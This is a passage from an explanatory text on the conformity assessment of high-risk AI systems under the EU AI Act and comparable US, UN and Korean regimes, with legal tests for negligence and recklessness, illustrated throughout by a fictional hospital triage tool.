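- It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary.
- It can require more evidence or more tests from the provider.
- If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
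- It can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have failed and on a reasoned request.

The notified body issues a certificate if the system conforms; otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

A provider can appeal the notified body's decision. A certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for products, and renewal requires a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body audits the provider, can test the system again, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

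In the product procedure, the certificate is issued under the law covering the product, but the assessor has the same powers over data, tests and models, and the retraining rule and audits still apply. An assessor looking at the triage tool could point to the 150 older patients and ask for the roughly 1,200 emergencies needed to give a good tool a fair chance of passing. It could also check whether any test patients had appeared in the training data. The provider's own reviewer could do both, but would have to tell colleagues that the release must wait.

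Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not sell consultancy that conflicts with their judgement. They need staff with experience of the relevant technology, and liability insurance unless the state covers the risk. Critics can still object that they have contracts with the companies they assess. The Act also requires notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens for providers, but not at the expense of the required rigour.

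### Declaration, marking, registration and records

After the assessment, the provider issues a signed EU declaration of conformity. It identifies the system, states that the system meets the requirements, and names any standards and notified body involved. It must also give the signatory's name and function and state that it is issued under the provider's sole responsibility. A system covered by both the AI Act and medical-device law needs only one declaration for both.

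By drawing up the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance, even when a notified body has issued a certificate. If the head of product signs a declaration covering patients of all ages after reading the failed result, it becomes evidence against the company. It shows who vouched for the tool and when, and the test report shows that this person had reason to doubt that the tool worked for all of those patients.

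The CE marking on software can be digital, as long as users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A hospital buyer who sees a CE marking without a number can therefore tell that no notified body was responsible for the procedure.

Providers of systems for listed uses register themselves and the system in the EU database before release. Public bodies that use such systems must also register their use, so the public hospital would have its own entry. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and entries on policing and migration are not public. The provider's entry includes the declaration, any certificate and, for most uses, the instructions, but it doesn't have to include the test reports.

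The provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality system's documents, the notified body's decisions and the declaration until ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider and the hospital must each keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

The test reports would show that the tool was weak on older patients, but an injured patient who sued two years later might find that the log of her own score no longer existed. A six-month retention period looks too short to suit the purpose of a tool that can contribute to a death, and a hospital that knows of an injury should save the relevant log at once.

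### Changes after the assessment

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment, even if the existing customer continues to use it.

For the triage tool, the likely answers are:

- A new colour for the warning messages needs no new assessment, unless it makes nurses misread the ranking.
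- Selling the tool to children's hospitals does need one, because the intended purpose has changed.
- Replacing the scoring formula with a large language model almost certainly needs one.
- Lowering the cut-off for patients aged 80 or over probably needs one if nobody planned for it, since the miss rate and the number of false alarms both change.

The last case is awkward because the change would make the tool safer for the people it currently serves worst. The provider can avoid the problem by documenting, before release, the range within which it may lower the cut-off, the test each new setting must pass, and how the tool will remain compliant. A change within those limits is then part of the provider's original assessment. Article 43 has an explicit rule of this kind for systems that continue to learn after release.

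Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider makes the decision about reassessment alone. A series of updates, each too minor to require a new assessment, could turn the tool into something nobody has assessed as a whole. Comparing each update with the version originally assessed, not just the previous one, would reveal this.

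A hospital that substantially modifies a system, or turns bed-planning software into a triage tool, becomes the provider and has to carry out the assessment itself. It could hardly check the system against Articles 8 to 15 without knowing how the original company built it, so it depends on that company's new duty to share documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes.

Suppose the original company tells the hospital that the recovery estimates are unreliable for patients with chest pain. If the hospital keeps using them for triage, it can no longer say it didn't know. If the company knew about the problem but didn't disclose it, the company is responsible for the omission. If the company is exempt from supplying information because it ruled out high-risk uses, the hospital may be unable to complete the assessment.

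### What it costs

The main official cost estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's value. Users would also spend roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

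Setting up a quality management system from scratch is much more expensive. The study behind the impact assessment estimated that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. A company with several products can spread this cost across them, and a medical-device maker has already paid most of it. For a start-up with one product, the cost could exceed the price of the AI system itself, which helps explain why the amendment extended the simplified rules to more firms.

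These figures are forecasts about a draft law, made before anyone had written the standards. They may well be too low for the triage tool, because testing it on older patients alone requires records of about 9,400 visits.

### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

Both are behind schedule, and the European Union gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. Each member state needs a national authority to designate its notified bodies, so delays in setting up these authorities also delay the designations.

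Standards are also disputed because they will define what words such as "appropriate" mean in practice. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the responsible organisations develop these standards. If the public can't see how a standard was developed, it is hard to tell whether a lenient test reflects engineering judgement or the wishes of the companies that will have to pass it.

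The AI Act's presumption of conformity depends on a general EU regulation on standardisation from 2012, which may also change. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a replacement.

To speed up the designation of notified bodies, the amendment lets organisations that want to work under both the AI Act and a product law submit one application and undergo one assessment, where the product law provides for this. A new Annex XIV divides the work into codes, so that a body approved for one technology can't automatically assess another. An assessor of the triage tool would need the code for medical devices and probably those for machine learning on structured data and on text. The Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and the activities each can carry out, which a provider should check before signing a contract.

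Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can temporarily assess AI requirements too, if their existing approval covered independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the AI requirements for devices start to apply. A provider that needs an assessment in the summer of 2028 could have to wait.

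### Can providers be trusted to assess themselves?

For most listed high-risk uses, the provider sets the thresholds, runs the tests, writes and checks the technical documentation, and signs the declaration of conformity. A company facing a release date and pressure from investors has a strong incentive to approve its own work, and nobody else has to agree before the system goes on sale.

The provider signs the declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility and remains open to inspection. Authorities can demand the documentation and logs, and a false declaration can lead to fines. If the provider is outside the EU, its EU representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the documents and carried out the procedure. The representative must also resign and inform the authority if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. Importers and distributors must make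 their own checks.

Most of these checks concern whether documents exist. An importer has to verify that there is a technical file and a CE marking, but it doesn't have to ask why the file covers only 150 older patients. An authority could ask, but it would need staff who understand the statistics and a reason to pick this file, and the first such reason might be a death.

A similar argument is under way about the most capable general-purpose models, which come under different rules. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have written an open letter to EU leaders about these models (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. Their argument applies at least as strongly to hiring or triage software, which has many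 more providers to check.

The reply is therefore much stronger on assigning blame than on preventing harm. A signed declaration and a dated file make it easier to establish afterwards what the provider knew, but they do little to protect the first patient whom the tool ranks too low. Requiring notified bodies to assess every listed use would help only if there were enough competent ones, and at present such a rule might mostly cause delays. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can still extend Annex VII, which requires assessment by a notified body, to other listed uses, taking into account how well internal control works and how much capacity notified bodies have.

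A hospital can make its purchase conditional on seeing the signed test reports, including results by age group, without waiting for an authority to ask questions. The provider has to keep these reports on file anyway, so a refusal would be informative.

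## Medical devices, vehicles, Korean law and frontier models

For most listed uses, the EU leaves the assessment to the provider. Other laws divide the work differently, which affects what records exist when someone gets hurt, and whether anyone outside the company has read them. (Frontier models, in the last row, are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the leading chatbots.)

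| System | Who tests it | Who decides on release | Main evidence | When the system changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device, US | Manufacturer | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Equivalence to a device already on sale, or proof of safety and effectiveness | New submission for significant changes outside an agreed plan |
| Car, US | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Compliance with federal standards, which don't cover how well a computer drives | Manufacturer decides; fixing a safety defect is a recall |
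| Automated vehicle, new UN regulation | Manufacturer, with audits and checks by the authority | National approval authority | A safety case | Authority must approve changes that affect the approval |
| High-impact AI, South Korea | Operator | Operator | Risk plan and supporting records | No approval to renew |
| Frontier model | Developer, sometimes with a government institute | Developer | Evaluations against limits the developer mostly sets itself | Usually a new or updated report |

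### Medical devices in the United States

Before selling the triage tool to an American hospital, the provider would have to work out whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals, but only if they can check the basis for each recommendation themselves and don't rely mainly on the software. A triage nurse on a busy night can't do much checking, so the tool probably needs authorisation. Where this line falls matters because software can reach hospitals without an FDA review, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

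A manufacturer has three main routes to the market:

- **510(k) clearance.** The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that its device is as safe and effective.
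- **De Novo classification.** This is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective under a set of controls, such as particular tests or warnings. If the FDA agrees, later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate.
- **Premarket approval.** This is for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer must prove safety and effectiveness with scientific evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical trials.

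On every route the manufacturer does the testing, and the FDA reviews the results, asks for more if it needs to, and decides. (The route can also affect what an injured patient may sue for.)

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist reading them, through the De Novo route. The manufacturer had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, against thresholds it had fixed in advance. The same year, the FDA also used De Novo to authorize ContaCT, which alerts stroke specialists to suspicious brain scans. Makers of similar alert software have since been able to use the easier 510(k) route.

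A tool can be equivalent to one already on sale and still exceed its provider's own error limit. Suppose the existing triage tool misses 2% of emergencies among patients aged 80 or over. The fictional provider's tool could also miss 2% and be equivalent, even though the provider's own limit is 1%.

Nearly all AI devices have come through this route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's public list (96%) had 510(k) clearance. The list had grown to 1,614 entries by its update of 4 September 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs, which adds that the FDA doesn't consider it comprehensive. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of the devices uses generative AI.

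Most listed devices analyze medical images. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* covers a July 2026 analysis of every device listed through the end of 2025, which found that growth was concentrated in specialties that rely heavily on images. A tool that ranks patients by pulse, blood pressure and a nurse's notes would have fewer predicates to choose from.

Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence behind these devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the FDA describing its work as "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", including whether the studies covered suitably diverse patients. But of the 1,016 AI devices authorised by December 2024, 158 had public documents with no detail about the AI, and another 291 had only general terms such as "artificial intelligence".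 The FDA also sees a confidential file, so these gaps don't show that the evidence was poor. However, a hospital often can't judge the evidence from public documents, and an injured patient's lawyer may need a court order to see that file.

### Plans for changing a medical device

Normally a manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is slow for software that developers want to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again.

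FDA guidance recommends that a plan for updating a medical device's AI have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second is a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the results needed to pass them, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

A plan for the triage tool might cover lowering the cut-off for patients aged 80 or over, if each new cut-off met the 1% limit on fresh cases. It wouldn't cover extending the tool to children, because that would change its intended use.

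The AI Act also lets a provider specify some changes in advance, but under internal control nobody outside the company has to read the plan. In the US, by contrast, the FDA has agreed to the protocol, and an investigator can compare the company's update log with it.

Congress also addressed the risk of gradual drift. A competitor that wants to use the tool as a predicate must compare its device with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the plan.

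### Vehicles in the United States and Europe

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve them before sale. The agency can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls.

The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and protection in a crash, but none yet measures how well a computer drives. A company can therefore add a driverless system to an otherwise compliant car without first showing NHTSA that the system drives safely. States fill part of the gap. California, for example, requires companies to get a permit before testing or deploying driverless cars on its roads.

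The federal position may change, because the Trump administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to start by asking the public how it should assess them, and expects to produce tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable. Self-certification depends on such tests, because a manufacturer can't certify its own car unless it knows exactly what counts as a pass.

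In Europe a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer applies to a national authority, a designated technical service runs or witnesses the tests, and the authority decides. The European Commission (2025) explains that the EU builds many UN vehicle regulations into this system, either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules. Changes to the UN regulations therefore matter to European carmakers.

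### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely less on fixed tests with a pass mark than on these elements:

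- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer sets out how it controls safety from design to the end of the vehicle's life, and submits to an audit.
- **Several kinds of testing.** The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that each test environment is credible.
- **A safety case.** Connected Automated Driving describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
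- **Monitoring after sale.** The manufacturer reports serious events to the authorities, and the vehicle records safety data.

A safety case might claim that a driverless taxi stops for pedestrians who step out at night in the rain. The argument would be that the taxi detects them early enough at every speed it is allowed to drive. The evidence might be two million simulated crossings, 400 runs with a dummy on a wet track, and a few months of supervised driving. If the simulated taxi stops in 22 metres and the real one takes 27, the manufacturer has to explain the difference before it can rely on the simulations.

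This approach makes sense statistically because no road test of reasonable length can demonstrate a low death rate, as Kalra and Paddock showed. A short list of fixed tests wouldn't be enough either, since engineers could tune the car to pass them.

The disadvantage is that two competent authorities can read the same safety case and disagree. This matters more because under the 1958 agreement, which covers most European countries and Japan, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News. A manufacturer could apply to whichever authority it expects to be most lenient.

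For an investigator, though, a safety case could be more useful than a pass certificate, because it shows what the manufacturer believed and why. Suppose the manufacturer assumed that a remote operator always answers within ten seconds, but the company's logs show that operators often took thirty. Anyone who signed the safety case after reading those logs would have trouble calling a crash caused by a slow response an honest error.

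UN News reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. The secretary of the working party behind them told AFP he expected them to take effect in January 2027, which fits better with the six months the 1958 agreement gives countries to object to a new regulation. On that timetable, manufacturers can't yet get approval under the UN regulation.

The United States, Canada and China voted for an identical set of rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which provides no mutual recognition. Sidley (2026), a US law firm, notes that each country must then complete its own rule-making process. Until NHTSA does so, the UN rules don't bind anyone selling a car in the US.

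Cars also change after sale, since manufacturers send them new software. In Europe, a manufacturer must check whether an update affects the car's approval and go back to the authority if it does. In the US, it can generally send an update without prior approval, but it must report a recall if the update fixes a safety defect.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves both the testing and the release decision to the business that offers the system. (A tool that is also a medical device needs separate authorisation under Korea's device laws.) Once a business has concluded that its AI is high-impact, it must do the following, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from a Korean law firm:

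- tell users in advance that the product relies on high-impact AI, unless this is obvious
- run a risk management plan
- plan how it will explain the system's results
- protect users
- have people supervise the system
- keep documents showing that it did all this, for five years

It must also publish the main points of these plans on its website or at its premises, along with the names and contact details of the people who supervise the AI. It can leave out trade secrets. The EU doesn't require providers to name these supervisors publicly. A supervisor who is publicly named will probably read the risk plan more carefully.

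None of these duties sets a pass mark. A company could write a plan for the triage tool that mentions older patients and still never test the tool on enough of them. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports similar criticism that the paperwork covers processes and does little to address whether the resulting systems are safe. Companies complain instead that the duties demand too much, and in a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% didn't feel ready to comply.

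Korean law does not require operators to have high-impact AI certified, though English-language accounts disagree about this. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which publishes official translations, gives Article 30 the heading "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". The article lets the ministry support certification that organisations arrange voluntarily. It also requires operators of high-impact AI to make an effort to get certified in advance, which is probably why the accounts disagree. The Act sets no fine for failing to make that effort.

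The impact assessment works similarly. According to the law firm Cooley, operators must "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use the AI in a product, while Shin & Kim describe the assessment as optional. Public bodies must give priority to products that have one, so a company that sells to public hospitals has a commercial reason to write it even though nobody will fine the company for skipping it. If the company made no effort to assess the effect and a patient was hurt, the patient's lawyer could ask why it hadn't.

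An operator faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, if it fails to tell users about the AI, fails to appoint a required Korean representative, disobeys a corrective order or refuses an inspection. A company without a risk plan would be fined only if it ignored an order from the ministry to write one, so for the safety duties the fine punishes defiance more than carelessness. Lee doubts that the amount would matter to most medium-sized or large companies. An order to suspend a dangerous service, which Cooley says the ministry can issue, would probably worry them more.

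The Ministry of Science and ICT is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except for serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. If the triage tool contributed to a death, the ministry could investigate immediately. It is less clear whether the ministry would investigate the case of the 58-year-old woman, who survived with a damaged heart.

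### Rules for frontier models

A frontier model has no single intended purpose, so its developer can't test it on a sample of the people it is for, as the triage provider can. The rules for these models mostly concern rare, very large harms, such as help with making biological weapons. A law may include a duty to evaluate a model, a duty to publish, or a power to stop a release, but often not all three.

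| Rule or programme | Duty to evaluate | Duty to publish | Power over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, including adversarial testing | Limited; most reporting goes to the Commission | No approval in advance, but the Commission can order a model off the market | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Under the developer's own framework | Yes | None | In force since January 2026 |
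| New York RAISE Act | Under the developer's own framework | Yes | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, Article 32 | Yes, across the system's lifetime | No; results go to the ministry | No approval in advance | In force, with the grace period |
| US government testing | Voluntary | No | None | Operating |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | No | None | Operating |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The other laws in the table start at 10²⁶, ten times as many. The EU requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including with testers who try to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

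A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show compliance. Signatories to its safety chapter set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk to be within that limit. They normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

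The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers mostly matter once a model is on the market, so a developer that is confident in its own tests can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 was the first US state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about the results. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part.

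California doesn't specify any test, so a developer can comply by setting itself an easy one and passing it. But the developer breaks the law if it publishes a strict threshold and then ignores it, because it must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This makes fault easier to prove, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the published thresholds vague.

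New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 dropped that prohibition. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

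New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so an injured person can't get one simply by asking the state. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

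Illinois has also passed a frontier-model law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, classes all three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

These laws would do little for a patient whom a triage tool ranks too low. In New York, a catastrophic risk has to involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If a frontier model inside the triage tool ranked a hundred heart attack patients too low on a hundred different nights, the harm wouldn't qualify. The rules for high-risk systems and medical devices would have to cover those errors.

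### Government testing and the power to block a release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates models before release under agreements with developers. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. Neither body can demand access or stop a release.

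President Trump extended the voluntary approach in an executive order of 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified method of measuring models' hacking abilities and to invite developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to the most capable models. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

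Secrecy is understandable when tests concern cyberattacks, but it makes the results harder to use as evidence. If government testers warned a developer about a dangerous ability and the developer released the model anyway, the warning would be strong evidence of recklessness, but a court might never see it. A developer that passed might likewise be unable to show the court how demanding the test was.

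Some members of Congress want to go further. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court, that the bill would override state AI laws, and that the negotiators hadn't yet published a text.

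The Senate draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Stan says the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests. If the developer runs them, the evidence of whether it met its duty will come mostly from the developer.

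## Telling honest error, negligence and wilful misconduct apart

An 84-year-old man arrives at the emergency department confused and slightly short of breath. His pneumonia is spreading into his blood, but a heart drug keeps his pulse slow and he has no fever. The triage tool puts him near the bottom of the list. He waits four hours and dies the next morning.

If prompt antibiotics would have saved him, courts would mostly judge the provider's fault by general legal tests, some of which come from cases about barges, deep fryers and a street race. In the EU, the tests also differ by country. De Graaf and Veldt (2022), in *The AI Act and Its Impact on Product Safety, Contracts and Liability*, noted that the draft AI Act did not harmonise private-law remedies. The final Act contains no general test of fault either.

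### What a careful provider would have done

Many US courts draw on the Restatements of the American Law Institute, which set out case law as a series of rules. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, quotes the third Restatement of Torts on the main factors for judging whether someone took reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions against it.

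Zipursky explains that "foreseeable" refers to how the risk would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand, even if a later calculation gives a different figure. A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody at the company foresaw it. The Restatement's comments add that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is. A provider that knew nothing about how its tool performed on patients over 80 would therefore have to explain why it hadn't checked.

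The Principles of European Tort Law also use the reasonable-person standard, but take into account the expertise expected of someone carrying on the activity. The triage tool's maker would therefore be compared with a competent maker of clinical software, who would consult emergency doctors and a statistician. A start-up that consulted neither could hardly defend itself by saying its programmers didn't know that older patients often have muted vital signs.

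Chamberlain (2022), in *The Risk-Based Approach of the European Union's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describes a four-step inventory with examples mainly from Swedish law. A court considers the risk of damage, how bad the damage could be, what else the defendant could have done, and whether the defendant could have realised all this. It then weighs the first two against the last two. The answer depends heavily on the circumstances, such as how many people were in the park when someone kicked a ball. Chamberlain contrasts this with the AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance. The triage tool is high-risk however well its provider tested it, so its category is little help in judging whether the provider was careless.

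The harm must also result from the risk that made the conduct careless. In the Restatement's example, a father gives his child a loaded gun and she drops it on someone's foot. He was careless because the gun might go off, but an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so he isn't liable. By the same reasoning, failing to test the tool on patients over 80 could support a claim by the family of the 84-year-old man, but not one by the 58-year-old woman whose heart attack the tool missed. Her lawyer would need to find a failing that affected patients like her.

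Common practice in an industry is good evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In March 1928, two barges carrying coal sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed a forecast that should have sent them to shelter. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, still held the tugs liable. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the court said a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices. A triage provider that skipped a cheap and useful test could likewise be negligent even if its competitors skipped it too.

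### The price of an extra study

Judge Learned Hand wrote that opinion and, 15 years later, the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the source of the best-known formula in negligence law. In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

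Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

He gave no figures for the barge. The court held that its owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner couldn't recover all of its loss from the companies that had let the barge drift.

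The triage provider can assign values to the formula's terms, though it has to guess some of them. Suppose B, the cost of collecting the 1,200 emergency cases it needs among patients aged 80 or over, is €200,000.

Suppose also that 20 hospitals use the tool, each with 830 such emergencies a year. If the true miss rate is 2%, and the study would have led the provider to cut it to 1%, the study would prevent 166 misses in the first year. If one miss in ten causes serious harm, and a court values that harm at €100,000 per patient, L is €1.66 million. If there was a one-in-four chance before release that the miss rate was this high, then

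P × L = 0.25 × €1.66 million = €415,000

This is about twice what the study would have cost, so the provider was negligent to leave it out. The study would have been worth paying for as long as the chance of such a miss rate was above 12%.

The result depends on the scale of use. At a single hospital, L would be only €83,000, which is less than the study costs, even if the miss rate were certain to be 2%. The provider would have to consider cheaper precautions, such as asking nurses to recheck older patients every 20 minutes.

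The result also changes if the precaution does harm. Perry (2024) finds very few signs that courts are willing to count the harm a precaution does to other people. Suppose the study delays the tool's use on older patients by three months, and the tool would have caught five more of their emergencies per hospital each year than nurses do alone. The delay would then cause 25 misses across the 20 hospitals, or €250,000 of harm on the same assumptions. Adding the price of the study brings the burden to €450,000, and the formula no longer supports holding the tool back. The provider might still be negligent, because it could have released the tool with the nurses' rechecks in place and done the study at the same time.

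According to Perry, the predominant view is that the formula serves to encourage efficient conduct. People who object to putting a price on a death will object to the formula, and the Restatement keeps the balancing but not the algebra. A lawyer for either side can change the result by changing one guess. The calculation is therefore most useful as evidence if the provider did it before release, because a court can then see which risks the provider considered and how it valued them.

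### Recklessness and conditional intent

Recklessness, unlike negligence, depends on what the person was thinking. The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, defines it as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would have behaved. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the culpability rules of 25 US states, all shaped by the Code.

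The Code's definition of negligence also requires a gross deviation, so a company can owe damages for carelessness that is not serious enough to be criminal negligence.

In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about threats, the U.S. Supreme Court ranked the Model Penal Code's four mental states. Purpose is the most blameworthy, followed closely by knowledge, or awareness that a result is practically certain. Recklessness is well below both because it involves too little concern about a risk rather than awareness that harm is coming. Negligence is lowest. Under the Code, proof of a higher state also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and a prosecutor who can't prove knowledge may still be able to prove recklessness.

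The Code's definition of knowledge causes problems for anything used on a large scale. Even a careful provider of a triage tool is practically certain that the tool will miss some emergencies. Read literally, the definition would make that provider's conduct "knowing" because, unlike the definition of recklessness, it doesn't mention whether the risk was justified. That can't be right for a tool that saves more people than it harms. One solution is to ask whether the provider knew that this patient, or patients with his particular problem, would come to harm. Another is to excuse the provider because it chose the lesser evil.

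German criminal law separates intent from negligence and has no category of recklessness. The dividing line is between conditional intent (dolus eventualis) and conscious negligence. The person foresees the harm in both cases, so the two differ in the person's attitude to it.

The leading recent case began shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, when two men raced their cars through central Berlin. One of them, whom the court calls H, ran a red light at 160 to 170 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and killed another driver. The Berlin court convicted both men of murder. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, overturned those convictions in 2018, but a second trial again ended in murder convictions.

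In *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2020), the BGH upheld the murder conviction of one driver, H, but overturned the other driver's because the trial court hadn't shown that the two men had a joint plan to kill. A person has conditional intent to kill if they recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote result, and either approve of it or resign themselves to it for the sake of their goal, even if they are indifferent to the death or wish it wouldn't happen. A person is consciously negligent if they do not accept the death and trust "seriously and not only vaguely" that it won't occur. Danger is strong evidence of both awareness and acceptance, but courts must consider all the circumstances.

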